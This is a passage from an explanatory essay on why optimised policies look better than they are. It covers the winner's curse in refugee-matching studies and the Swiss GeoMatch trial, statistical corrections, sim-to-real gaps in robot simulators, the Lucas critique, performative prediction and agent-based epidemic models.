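Researchers often rely on this kind of evaluation. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal in the field, for papers that estimate a model from data, use it to optimise a decision and report the improvement in the abstract. They found 55. Of these, 53 used a model to estimate the new policy's outcomes, and 35 of those used the same model to choose the policy. Twenty-five papers cited the model's accuracy in support of the result, and 19 cited its stability. Nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, but none of those intervals accounted for the search for the best policy. The survey covers only one journal and doesn't show how many of the reported gains are false.

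The team used refugee matching to find out how large a false gain could be in a realistic case. Governments and resettlement agencies must divide arriving refugees among places with limited capacity. In 2018, researchers proposed predicting each refugee's chance of employment in each place and choosing the assignment with the highest predicted total employment. Published evaluations of such methods, all using models, reported employment gains of 22 to 75 per cent.

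Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version with 43 locations and matched its statistics to the American data from the 2018 work. Each refugee's chance of a job was the average of a personal figure and a figure for the location, so no reassignment could raise the expected number of jobs. Suppose two refugees have personal figures of 60 and 20 per cent, and two towns have figures of 40 and 20 per cent. If the first refugee goes to the better town, the two refugees' chances are 50 and 20 per cent. If they swap, the chances are 40 and 30 per cent. The expected number of jobs is 0.7 both times.

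The team trained models on 33,000 artificial refugees, used them to place another 1,000, and repeated the exercise 250 times. The 2018 method, which uses boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees), produced estimated gains of around 60 per cent. Two other types of model produced smaller false gains, though their order changed when the team altered the simulation's settings.

A common check is to retrain the model on random resamples of the data and see whether the predicted gain remains. The false gain remained in full for a penalised linear model, and it shrank but stayed large for boosted trees. An "honest" random forest lost most of its false gain in this version of the test but still had large errors in others.

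Inverse probability weighting was right on average but too noisy to be useful. If the 43 locations were equally large, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would have gone to their recommended location by chance.

This is why Bastani and colleagues consider medium-sized datasets the most dangerous. Models built from few records are visibly unstable, so nobody trusts them, and when there are very many records, weighting gives a precise answer. With a medium-sized dataset, here about 30,000 records, a model can pass every standard test while the unbiased estimate is too imprecise to show whether the model is wrong.

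### The same question on real records

The artificial test shows that the 2018 method can estimate a large gain when there is none. It can't show whether the gain in the real data was false, as the critics acknowledge. They had sent their criticism to the method's developers before publishing it. The developers replied in May with estimates that don't depend on the model being right. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) reanalysed placements by a large American resettlement agency, which had assigned refugees without family ties more or less at random. They kept the original predictions and assignments and applied weighting and doubly robust estimates. The observed employment rate was 33.7 per cent.

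| Method | Estimated gain (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, as in 2018 | 13.2 | none given |
| Weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Doubly robust, local variant | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

The local variant uses the share of matches among the people whom the algorithm would send to a location, instead of the general probability of being sent there. The team also varied the assignment method, the treatment of small locations and the source of the propensities, and repeated the analysis with newer models on all placements from 2016. The resulting 30 estimates are all positive, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points. Six of the intervals include zero, and a seventh starts at 0.000.

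The thirty positive estimates are weaker evidence than thirty independent ones would be, because they come from two overlapping groups of refugees. If chance made the algorithm look better in one estimate, it probably did so in most of the others.

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the 2018 results. The estimates make it unlikely that the whole gain was false, but they leave its size very uncertain. An interval from −4.5 to 23.6 is compatible with a true gain of either 13 points or 4. If the true gain was 4 points, two thirds of the original figure was not real.

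The two teams also disagree about regularisation. Bansak and colleagues suggest that it protected them from overstating the gain. Their models pull predictions towards the average, so they probably understate how much better one place is than another for a given refugee, and the true gain could exceed the prediction. In the two-town example, however, regularisation creates a difference between places that doesn't exist. Which effect occurs depends on what the method shrinks. Shrinking the differences between places makes the model underestimate the gain, while shrinking a general effect in a place with few records makes that place look too good for some people. The accuracy score doesn't show which of these has happened.

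Together, the two papers show that the 2018 method estimates a large gain whether or not one exists, so its estimate alone is not evidence of a real gain. The evidence for a real gain comes from the outcomes of refugees who went to the recommended places, and there were too few of them to estimate how large the gain is.

### What the Swiss trial found

Switzerland had meanwhile tested the method directly. According to Stanford HAI's *Using Machine Learning To Help Refugees Succeed* (2023), the 2018 analysis had projected that employment would rise by roughly 40 per cent in the United States and 75 per cent in Switzerland. The Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*, a description of good practice for governments, cited simulated gains of 40 to 70 per cent when both countries were already using the GeoMatch tool.

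The trial began in January 2020, and Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues reported the results in September 2026 in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*. They analysed 2,000 cases, each a single refugee or a family. For a random half of the cases, placement officers at the Swiss migration authority saw the canton that GeoMatch recommended. For the rest, the officers saw a canton drawn at random under the same rules, which approximates the normal procedure. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which kind of recommendation a case had received, and the officers followed 97 per cent of the recommendations.

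Each group had its own identical set of places, so treated refugees could not take the best places from the others, and the algorithm could not improve results by sending more people to cantons with strong labour markets. Any improvement had to come from matching people to cantons better.

Before they received any employment data, the researchers fixed the main outcome as the share of months that adults worked in their first three years. This share was 22.3 per cent in the control group and 2.2 percentage points higher with GeoMatch (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 4.33), a relative gain of about 10 per cent. The effect grew with time. After 36 months, 47.7 per cent of control cases had at least one adult in work, and GeoMatch raised this by 5.2 points (1.10 to 9.25), or about 11 per cent. Several of the researchers had developed the tool, but the blinding and the use of official registers gave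 them little opportunity to influence the outcomes.

The forecast was in the right direction but far too large. Even the upper end of the interval at 36 months is a relative gain of about 19 per cent, compared with the projected 75 per cent.

The winner's curse is only one possible reason for the gap. The pandemic began weeks after the launch and changed the labour market the model had been trained on. The tool had no data on refugees' education, occupation or language skills beyond their native language. Quotas for each nationality ruled out many promising matches, and the algorithm could use only half of the cases and places. For these reasons, Bansak and colleagues regard the trial as a conservative test. Since they randomised only the recommendation, comparing the two groups can't show how much each factor contributed.

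The results by year give some support to the pandemic explanation. Among refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, the gain in months worked was 3.9 points (1.11 to 6.68), or about 17 per cent, while the 2020 and 2021 groups showed no clear effect. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference between the periods is statistically borderline, with a p-value of 0.039 with adjustment for the refugees' characteristics and 0.070 without.

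They also checked whether refugees did better in cantons that the model ranked higher for them. In the pandemic years, rank had almost no relation to employment within the upper half of the ranking, where the algorithm placed most people. A model can separate good cantons from bad ones and still fail to identify the best of the good ones, but the optimiser mostly chooses among the good ones.

A gain of this size is still worth having. Bansak and colleagues estimate that each treated adult worked 0.7 months more over three years, which saved the government about 1,300 Swiss francs after an assumed running cost of 50 francs, not counting the cost of developing the tool. A policy that is cheap to run could fall far short of its forecast and still pay for itself, but an expensive training programme that the government approved because it expected a 75 per cent gain might not.

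### How to correct for the search

Setting some records aside for evaluation removes the part of the curse that comes from chance, but only if the held-out outcomes themselves enter the estimate. In four of the 53 surveyed papers, the authors instead trained a second model on the held-out data and used that model to evaluate the policy. In the dose example, this would produce 99.5 again.

The reserved records also give less protection each time the agent uses them. If the agent checks 100 finalists on these records and keeps the best, the winner's score is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of the new estimates. The same bias builds up more slowly if the agent keeps revising a policy based on its result and checking it again. An office could prevent this by letting the agent check the reserved records only once, or by denying it access to them.

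Doubly robust estimates on held-out records give more protection, since even a very bad model can't bias them if the propensities are known and there is overlap. But their intervals were wide in the American study. Bansak and colleagues tried to narrow them by simplifying the policy so that more records matched it, treating all locations with less than 1 per cent of placements as one. The doubly robust interval on the original data narrowed only slightly, from 28.1 points to 26.3. The simplified policy also differs from the original, since it sends people to the small locations at random.

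The problem is easier to correct when the agent compares a few options that would apply to everybody, such as ten letters in a randomised trial. The average outcome for each letter is an unbiased estimate, and statisticians can correct for the bias that comes from picking the highest. Bastani and colleagues warn that these corrections don't carry over to policies that use a model to choose an action for each person.

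Shrinkage reduces every estimate in proportion to its noise before the agent compares them. If true effects spread around zero with standard deviation t and an estimate has a chance error of s, both following a bell curve, the best guess at the true effect is:

shrunken estimate = estimate × t² / (t² + s²)

Suppose letter A shows a gain of 6 points with a chance error of 4, letter B shows a gain of 3 points with a chance error of 1, and t is 2. The formula shrinks A's gain to 1.2 points and B's to 2.4, so B now ranks higher. In the earlier example with 1,000 letters, the formula reduces the apparent gain of 7.2 points to the true average of 1.4.

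The prediction depends on t, the spread of the letters' true effects, which the agent could get wrong. Had it assumed a spread of 4 points instead of 1, it would have predicted a gain of 5.8. With many letters, the agent can estimate t from the scores, because their variance is t² + s². But if the scores come from a simulator, the simulator's errors add to their spread and look like real differences between letters. The agent would then shrink its estimates too little, and it could detect this only with results from real claimants.

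A more cautious rule is to choose the policy with the highest lower bound, not the highest estimate. With the usual 95 per cent intervals, the lower bound on the gain is −1.8 points for letter A and 1.0 for letter B, so the agent chooses B. If every lower bound is below zero, it keeps the current letter. Bastani and colleagues describe several such methods. Some penalise a policy for departing from the old one, and others look for the policy most likely to show a statistically significant improvement. Developers can also train simulators to be harder for an optimiser to exploit.

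A lower bound has to account for the number of options being compared. Of 1,000 useless letters, about 25 will have a 95 per cent interval entirely above zero. The agent would have to subtract about four standard deviations from each estimate, instead of two, to make even one such error unlikely.

The bound must also account for errors in the model itself, which is much harder. In the dose example, unlimited records reduce the statistical uncertainty to zero, so the lower bound for dose 1 is still 99.5. Three of the surveyed papers guard against model error by assuming the worst parameter values within some range, but a straight line with a slightly lower slope still makes dose 1 look best.

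When the bound does reflect the lack of evidence, caution can keep an agent from finding a better policy. No mover who renewed on time the year before has ever received a reminder, so a realistic lower bound for the plan to write to movers is below the present 80 per cent. A pessimistic agent would therefore keep writing to late renewers, even if movers responded twice as well. It would never collect the records that could change its choice unless someone let it write to a few movers.

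## How do a simulator's errors become errors in its predictions?

A simulator can predict how movers would respond to a reminder letter even if no mover has ever received one. The difference between its prediction and the real result is the sim-to-real gap. Small errors at each step can add up to a large gap, and an agent that searches for the best simulated score tends to choose options for which the simulator's errors are largest. The best evidence on the size of the gap comes from robotics, because researchers can run the same policy in a simulator and on a real robot.

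### Four places where a simulator can be wrong

Let ψ be any measure of success, such as the share of claimants who renew on time. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the gap for a policy π as its result in the simulator minus its result in the world:

G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π)

A positive gap means the simulator predicts too high a result. When an agent compares two policies, the error in the predicted gain is G(target) − G(present), so equal errors cancel. But if the simulator is 4 points too high for letters to movers and only 1 point too high for the present rule, it overstates the gain by 3 points, twice the 1.5 points the office hopes for.

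The survey divides the causes by what the agent observes, what its actions do, how the system moves on and what counts as success. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply this division to agents built on language models. In a benefits office run by such agents, the differences might be:

| Source of the gap | In the simulator | In the live service |
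|---|---|---|
| Observation | Claimants write in clear English | Some write in Chinese or Hindi, or make typing errors |
| Action | One tool sends letters | Two tools have the same name, and one has no description |
| Transition | Every database request succeeds | Some requests time out or return half a record |
| Reward | Only renewals count | Each look-up also costs money and takes time |

The observation gap alone can reverse a ranking of models. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which five models called software tools for users writing in different languages. With English requests, Qwen3-Next-80B made errors 5.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 13.5 per cent. With Chinese requests, the figures were 46.5 and 28.5 per cent. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered a value in Chinese where the software expected English. Newer models may do better, but an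 office that simulated only English-speaking claimants would have picked the worse of these two for Chinese speakers.

The four causes can overlap. If a letter goes out three days late, the error is in the action, but it also affects whether the claimant renews and therefore the agent's score.

### How small errors add up

An office deals with the same people month after month, so a simulator's error in one month changes the starting point for the next. The simulation lemma (Kearns and Singh, 2002) limits how far such errors can shift a policy's value. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states it for a system that earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A discount, γ, makes each step count slightly less than the one before. With γ = 0.99, a policy that earns 1 at every step has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so every policy's value lies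 between 0 and 100.

Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next situation, in any situation the policy could meet. If the simulator gets the rewards right, the lemma is:

|V_sim − V_real| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

If the simulator gets one step wrong, its prediction can be off by all the reward that follows, which is worth up to about 100. This can happen at effectively about 100 steps, so the bound on the value error is roughly 10,000 times δ, the error per step. An error of 0.1 per cent per step allows a value error of about 10. An error of 1 per cent allows 99, so the bound guarantees nothing.

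The classic bound is too pessimistic for larger errors because it lets the same probability go astray more than once. Lobel and Parr instead track the share that has not yet gone astray, which is at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps. Adding up the possible loss over all steps gives:

|V_sim − V_real| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

| Transition error per step | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
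| 0.01% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

No smaller bound is possible, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. An equivalent case in the office would be a simulator that assumes every enrolled claimant stays enrolled, when in reality 1 per cent drop out each month and never return. If a claimant earns a reward of 1 for every month in which she receives her payment, the simulator predicts a value of 100 when the true value is about 50, even though it is right about 99 claimants out of 100 every month.

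This is a worst case because every error goes in the same direction, loses the full reward and is permanent. If 10 per cent of the people who had dropped out returned each month, the true value would be about 92, and the same 1 per cent error would produce a gap of 8 points instead of 50. Many real services can correct mistakes in this way, but a simulator's developers can't count on it unless they know which errors are permanent, such as a claimant losing her home after a missed payment.

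The lemma compares one policy in two systems. An agent that picks the best policy in the simulator can lose up to twice the lemma's bound, because the simulator may overrate the policy the agent picks and underrate the one it should have picked. With a 1 per cent error, twice the tight bound is 99.5, so even the tight bound guarantees almost nothing about the agent's choice.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong test

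The δ in the lemma is the largest error in any situation. Developers usually report the average error over recorded situations, which can be tiny even when δ is large. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue that this makes average accuracy the wrong goal for a simulator that an agent will search for the best policy. A simulator can be 99 per cent accurate and still be wrong about one crucial step that the agent learns to repeat.

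The treatment-dose example showed the same problem for a single decision. Over many steps, a policy can also steer people into the situation that the simulator gets wrong and keep them there. For example, if the simulator wrongly predicts that anyone phoned twice in one day will renew, the agent can phone everyone twice, month after month.

Low accuracy can be harmless. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the picture badly, but it still gives every policy its correct value if the static affects no outcome. Training a simulator with limited capacity to predict the static may even make it worse at predicting what does affect outcomes.

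### Training a simulator against an opponent

Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator in a game. One player chooses a policy π to make the simulator's value error as large as possible, and the other adjusts the simulator M̂ to make that largest error as small as possible. With M for the real system:

min over M̂ of max over π of | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) |

Searching through all policies for the largest error is impractical, so the algorithm uses a neural network known as a critic to look for errors one step at a time:

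1. The critic compares real and simulated next situations, and learns where they differ most.
2. A data-collecting policy acts in the real system and earns a reward for reaching those places.
3. The simulator trains on the new records, and the cycle repeats.

Dann and colleagues prove that the simulator's largest error in estimating the value of any policy under consideration is at most a constant times the largest total of one-step errors that any of those policies can accumulate. The constant depends on how sharply the value changes between similar situations. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore be used to find the simulator's weak points, by training an agent whose reward is the simulator's error. If even the policy that accumulates the most error accumulates little, the simulator's value estimates must be close to correct for all the policies under consideration.

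Another of their guarantees depends on how well the training data covers the situations that policies visit. If some policy visits a situation up to 100 times as often as it appears in the training data, the bound on the value error is 100 times as large. If the situation never appears in the data, there is no guarantee. This is the same overlap problem as in off-policy evaluation, and the game addresses it by collecting new data. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that the step-by-step critic also gives up part of the original idea, because it looks for any large discrepancy, not only those that a policy could exploit.

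They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, such as a swinging pendulum and a hopping robot. The initial data contained too few examples of the hardest situations, such as a foot hitting the ground. The new method reduced prediction error in these situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with a simulator trained in the usual way. It is designed to accept a higher average error in exchange. For the pendulum, error in these situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. However, training with the new method could add data where the simulator was weak, while the usual simulator had only the initial data, so the extra data may account for much of the improvement.

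The next experiment was fairer because each method got a million steps in the real environment. The researchers then trained a policy from scratch entirely inside each simulator and ran it in the real environment. Policies trained in the new method's simulator came close to the best possible result in all four tasks, while those trained in a simulator built on data from an agent seeking ordinary rewards failed in three.

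The "real environment" in all these experiments was a physics program, where a million steps harm nobody. In a benefits office, the error-seeking policy would have to try actions on real claimants, and it would choose those actions because the simulator predicts their effects badly. The office would have to decide which of them were acceptable, and the guarantee would not cover policies that relied on the actions it ruled out.

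### Fitting, randomising and planning for the worst

Three older remedies require less from the real system. The most direct is to fit the simulator's parameters to the real system. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, did this for SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing robot arms. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the joints' stiffness and damping until the simulated arm followed the real arm's path. Before the adjustment, the simulated arm missed a drinks can that the real arm had picked up. When they deliberately used worse settings, the simulator's errors in ranking policies became two to three times as large.

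Fitting a simulator to records cannot add a mechanism that the simulator leaves out. Suppose the office's telephone system cuts people off once 60 callers are waiting, but the queue in the records never exceeded 40. A simulator with an unlimited queue can match those records perfectly, but it will never cut anyone off, whatever call length it is given. More records from the same quiet months won't reveal the omission.

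Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings during training so the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. For robots, developers vary features such as lighting, textures and camera positions. For software agents, Liu and colleagues suggest adding typing errors, confusing tools and random timeouts. Too much variation can make training unstable, and Da and colleagues describe methods that widen the range gradually as the policy improves. Randomising also can't prepare a policy for a fault that developers didn't think to include. An agent trained with timeout rates from 0 to 20 per cent may still fail when a database confirms a change it never made.

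Randomisation is less useful for measuring a policy than for training one, because a policy's average performance over many invented settings isn't the same as its performance in the real one. In SIMPLER's tests, results averaged over randomised scenes had a correlation of 0.778 with real success rates, compared with 0.924 when the simulated scene was matched to photographs of the real one.

Robust planning chooses the policy with the best result in the worst model of a set U:

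max over π of min over M in U of V_π(M)

Suppose the office knows only that an average call takes between 4 and 6 minutes. The simulator predicts these on-time renewal rates, in per cent:

| Policy | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 minutes | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send all letters on one day | 86 | 84 | 76 | 82 | 76 |
| Spread letters over the month | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |

An agent that randomises the call length and maximises the average renewal rate sends all the letters at once. A robust planner spreads them out, because the queue then stays short however long the calls take. If one of the planner's three models matches the true system, the renewal rate under its plan will be at least 81 per cent. But the real rate could be lower if letters sent late in the month reach some claimants after their deadline and none of the models includes this.

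The protection robust methods offer depends on having the right set of models. Dann and colleagues point out that these methods often need a known set, which isn't available when the simulator is learned from data. A very wide set is more likely to include the true model, but its worst model may be so bad that the planner never changes anything.

### Simulators that rank robots correctly

Robot arms are a good test of simulated evaluation because researchers can put the same objects back on the table and run the same policy again. A policy here is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. SIMPLER reports about 1,500 paired trials. Its simulator was meant to rank policies in the same order as real-world tests, not to reproduce their real success rates.

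The correlation of 0.924, an average over three kinds of task and six policies, measures how closely simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. It doesn't depend on their level, so a simulator whose success rates were all half the real ones would still have a correlation of 1. A common shortcut that uses no simulator, ranking policies by how closely their movements match recorded demonstrations, had a correlation of only 0.308.

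Li and colleagues also introduced a measure of ranking mistakes, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all the policies. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80, 78 and 40 per cent. A simulator that swaps the top two scores 0.013, while one that puts the worst policy first scores 0.39. SIMPLER's average was 0.056.

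Newer simulators often replace the equations of physics with a video model, which generates the next camera images from the robot's planned movements. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) checked one such simulator against more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. The trials lasted only eight seconds, and people had to score the videos, in which objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

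The same simulator also revealed dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, a robot told to close a laptop closed it while a pair of scissors lay on it. The team repeated the scene with real props, and the robot did the same.

Two studies from 2026 report even higher correlations with RoboArena, a large benchmark of trials on real robots. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies in a video model and got a correlation of 0.989. A language model that can also interpret images scored the progress in each video from 0 to 5. Pass-or-fail scoring ranked the policies less accurately, and it would have failed a policy whenever the video model made an object vanish. But a progress score can't show how often the robot will finish the job.

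*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies with 90 sessions each. The video model received each policy's sequence of actions and predicted the result, so the policies didn't have to react to generated images. They would have to do so in a test before their first real run.

### Correct rankings with wrong success rates

In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did better in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved when the robot touched it. Matching the simulated bin's weight to the real one might have reduced this error. *SO-101 Bench* concludes that comparisons between policies carry over to the real robot, and that simulated success rates are an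 upper bound on real ones.

Because the gaps differ by as much as 22 points, a simulator could rank a policy first even if that policy were 10 points worse than another in reality. The upper bound is specific to this simulator, since Google DeepMind's simulator underestimated real performance. Without real trials, an agent wouldn't know whether to adjust the figures up or down.

A high correlation can also hide mistakes about the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two video models with a standard physics simulator, which stands in for the real world. The weaker model's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator's results across eight policies, whose success rates ranged from 29 to 85 per cent. The three strongest policies succeeded in 79, 82 and 85 per cent of trials, but the model estimated 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7 per cent, which puts the best policy last of the three. PrimeSim's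 own model ranked all eight correctly and was never off by more than 7 points.

An agent that improves a policy step by step needs this finer accuracy because it usually has to choose among candidates that perform similarly. It also tunes the policy to score well in the simulator, whereas SIMPLER's developers tested policies trained on real robot data. According to *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a real robot by raising its simulated score. The paper tests each skill in many automatically generated scenes, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit the quirks of one scene.

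*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a simulated scene from one video of a real one. For policies that had not trained in the simulation, simulated and real results had an average correlation of 0.911 over seven tasks. Under the same protocol, the correlation for PolaRiS, an earlier simulator, was more than 0.59 lower, so a high correlation for one simulator is weak evidence that another predicts real results well.

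The team also trained policies on simulated demonstrations and then ran them on the real robot. The table shows success rates, in per cent, on the tasks they had trained for:

| Policy | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-specific model, before the training | 30 | 28 |
| General model, after the training | 51 | 45 |
| Robot-specific model, after the training | 61 | 46 |

Training improved the robot-specific model by 31 points in the simulator but only 18 on the real robot. The two trained policies were 10 points apart in simulation but only 1 point apart in reality. Before training, the simulator overestimated the robot-specific model by only 2 points, so a check at that stage would not have revealed that the gap would grow to 15 points after training.

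## What changes when the people in the system respond to the policy?

Claimants, drivers and taxpayers may change their behaviour in response to a new rule, whereas a plastic bin weighs the same whatever policy the robot follows. A simulator that correctly describes people's present behaviour can therefore be wrong about what they will do under the new rule.

Such errors are also harder to find than errors in a robot simulator, because researchers can repeat a robot trial with another policy but can't return a town to its earlier state to do the same. Rawat points out that researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, usually own the simulator and can generate millions of trial runs in it. Economists mostly have to work with records of what people chose to do.

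### Behaviour learned under the old rule

The economist Robert Lucas described the problem in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. Governments were using large statistical models to forecast the economy, and then using the same models to compare policies. Lucas wrote such a model as:

y_(t+1) = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does and ε is chance. The fitted numbers θ describe how people behave, such as the share of extra income they spend. To compare two policies, analysts changed x and kept θ the same. Lucas's objection, which economists call the Lucas critique, was that people decide how to behave partly based on what they expect the government to do. If λ is the government's rule for choosing x, the fitted numbers are θ(λ), and a new rule changes both x and θ.

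Household spending was one of his examples. Suppose a government has only ever made one-off payments, and households spent 30 per cent of each. A model fitted to those records predicts that households will also spend 30 per cent of a permanent monthly payment. But people who expect the money every month have less reason to save it, and might spend 90 per cent. A model can therefore forecast well for years under one policy and still be useless for comparing policies.

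Even a randomised trial can have this problem. In a trial, a reminder letter surprises claimants who have already noted the deadline themselves. Once the benefits office writes to every mover every year, some will rely on the letter instead of noting the deadline, and they will miss it when the letter goes to their old address. The trial doesn't measure the effect of a letter that claimants expect, which is what the office needs to know.

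An agent that learns a policy from records depends on the same kind of assumption. In *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent on COVID-19 data from 186 countries. Every seven days, the agent chose one of three levels of lockdown and one of three levels of travel restriction. Its reward combined falls in infections and deaths with rises in recoveries, as a percentage of the population. Over 100 simulated weeks, the agent's cumulative reward was about 12.5 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for the governments' actual decisions.

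The agent suspended flights in 98 per cent of its decisions. No country's records can show how people would respond to two years of near-constant suspension, so the comparison depends on them responding as they did to shorter suspensions. The agent also never chose a strict lockdown, although its reward did not penalise lockdowns. One plausible reason is that governments imposed strict lockdowns when outbreaks were getting worse, which would make lockdowns look ineffective in the records. Abdollahi and colleagues claim an advantage only within their simplified model. They note that real governments also used other measures and faced economic and political constraints that the model leaves out.

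### One driver and two thousand drivers

People also respond to one another or get in one another's way. Suppose a navigation app can divert drivers from a main road to a side street. The main road takes 30 minutes however many cars use it. The side street takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. A single diverted driver saves about 15 minutes, but if the app diverts 2,000 drivers, each of them takes 35 minutes, five more than on the main road.

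| Drivers diverted | Minutes on the side street | Minutes saved per driver | Total minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 296 |
| 750 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 5,625 |
| 1,500 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 35 | −5 | −10,000 |

Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, as with the overloaded telephone line in the benefits office. If the app's agent tests the diversion on 20 of the 2,000 drivers, chosen at random, it will measure a saving of 14.8 minutes each. That is correct for 20 drivers, but multiplying it by 2,000 gives a forecast of 29,600 minutes saved, when the full rollout wastes 10,000. Even a trial on half the drivers would show a saving instead of a loss, because 1,000 diverted drivers take 25 minutes each and still save five.

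A small trial can also make a change look worse than it is. An app for sharing lifts is of little use to 20 people scattered across a city, but it might work well if everyone had it.

The best policy in this example is to divert 750 drivers, which neither the small trial nor the full rollout would reveal. The agent could find it by diverting different shares of drivers on different days, or by using a simulator that includes congestion. A simulator fitted only to quiet days might leave congestion out, like the simulator with the unlimited telephone queue.

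### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Now suppose the app only publishes a forecast of the travel time on the side street, and drivers choose their own routes. On a quiet day the street takes 15 minutes, so the app forecasts 15 minutes for the next day. All 2,000 drivers then take the side street, and the trip takes 35 minutes. The forecast fit the old data but became wrong because drivers acted on it.

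Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write D(θ) for the distribution of the data that arise while a model with parameters θ is in use, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of prediction error. Ordinary training treats the data as fixed. In their framework a new model brings new data with it, so the useful question is whether a model is still the best one for the data it helps to create. A model that meets this condition is performatively stable:

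θ_stable = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ_stable)

Retraining a stable model on data collected while it is in use produces the same model. Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on how strongly people react. Suppose 60 more of the 2,000 drivers stay on the main road for each minute the forecast rises above 15. If the app always forecasts the previous day's time, starting at 15 minutes, its next forecasts will be 35, 23, 30.2 and 25.9 minutes before they eventually settle at 27.5. At that point, 1,250 drivers take the side street, and the trip takes 27.5 minutes, as forecast.

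If 150 drivers react to each extra minute instead, a forecast of 35 minutes empties the street. The next forecast is 15 minutes, so everyone comes back, and the forecasts alternate between 15 and 35 for ever. A forecast of 23 minutes would be stable, but retraining this way never reaches it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the data change little enough in response to the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped).

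A stable forecast isn't necessarily a good policy. When the app forecasts 27.5 minutes, it makes no error and its users save a total of 3,125 minutes, but diverting 750 drivers would save 5,625. Perdomo and colleagues also define a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss on the data that results from its use, and show that it can differ from the stable one. This loss measures prediction error, so even an optimal forecast may leave drivers with longer journeys than necessary.

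### Simulated people who react

An agent-based model can represent reactions like these because each simulated individual responds to the others. At every step, the software updates each individual's state based on its current state, what its neighbours are doing, the wider environment, and parameters shared by everyone. It then adds up the individual results to get totals such as the number of new infections. Researchers calibrate the model by adjusting the parameters until these totals match real records.

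Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models*, used this method to simulate all 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. The chance that a resident catches the virus in one step is:

p = 1 − exp(−β × S × infected neighbours / all neighbours)

S is the resident's susceptibility, and β measures how easily the virus spreads. With β = 3 and S = 1, a resident with ten neighbours, two of them infected, has a 45 per cent chance of infection. If one of the infected neighbours isolates at home, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

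A language model decided which simulated residents isolated and which went to work. Its prompt included a person's age, sex, income and area, the recent number of cases, the months since the pandemic began and any government payment. Residents with the same characteristics shared one probability for each decision, so about 400 queries could cover one weekly decision for the whole city. When cases rose, residents became less willing to work, which reduced workplace contact and slowed the spread.

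Chopra and colleagues present such models as a way to address the Lucas critique, since the simulated residents can react to conditions that have never occurred. This replaces the assumption that behaviour stays fixed with the assumption that a language model reacts to a new situation as real New Yorkers would.

The team checked the simulation against real data in two ways. In the first, simulated changes in the number of people working correlated positively with official figures in three of the city's five boroughs. In the second, the team calibrated three versions of the model and compared their forecasts with later records of infections over 16 weeks and unemployment over 80 weeks. The table shows the mean squared errors.

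| Simulated population | Unemployment | Infections |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million, one set of answers per type of person | 24.6 | 95 |
| 8.4 million, rules written by hand | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| 300, separate answers for each person | 57.0 | 4,312 |

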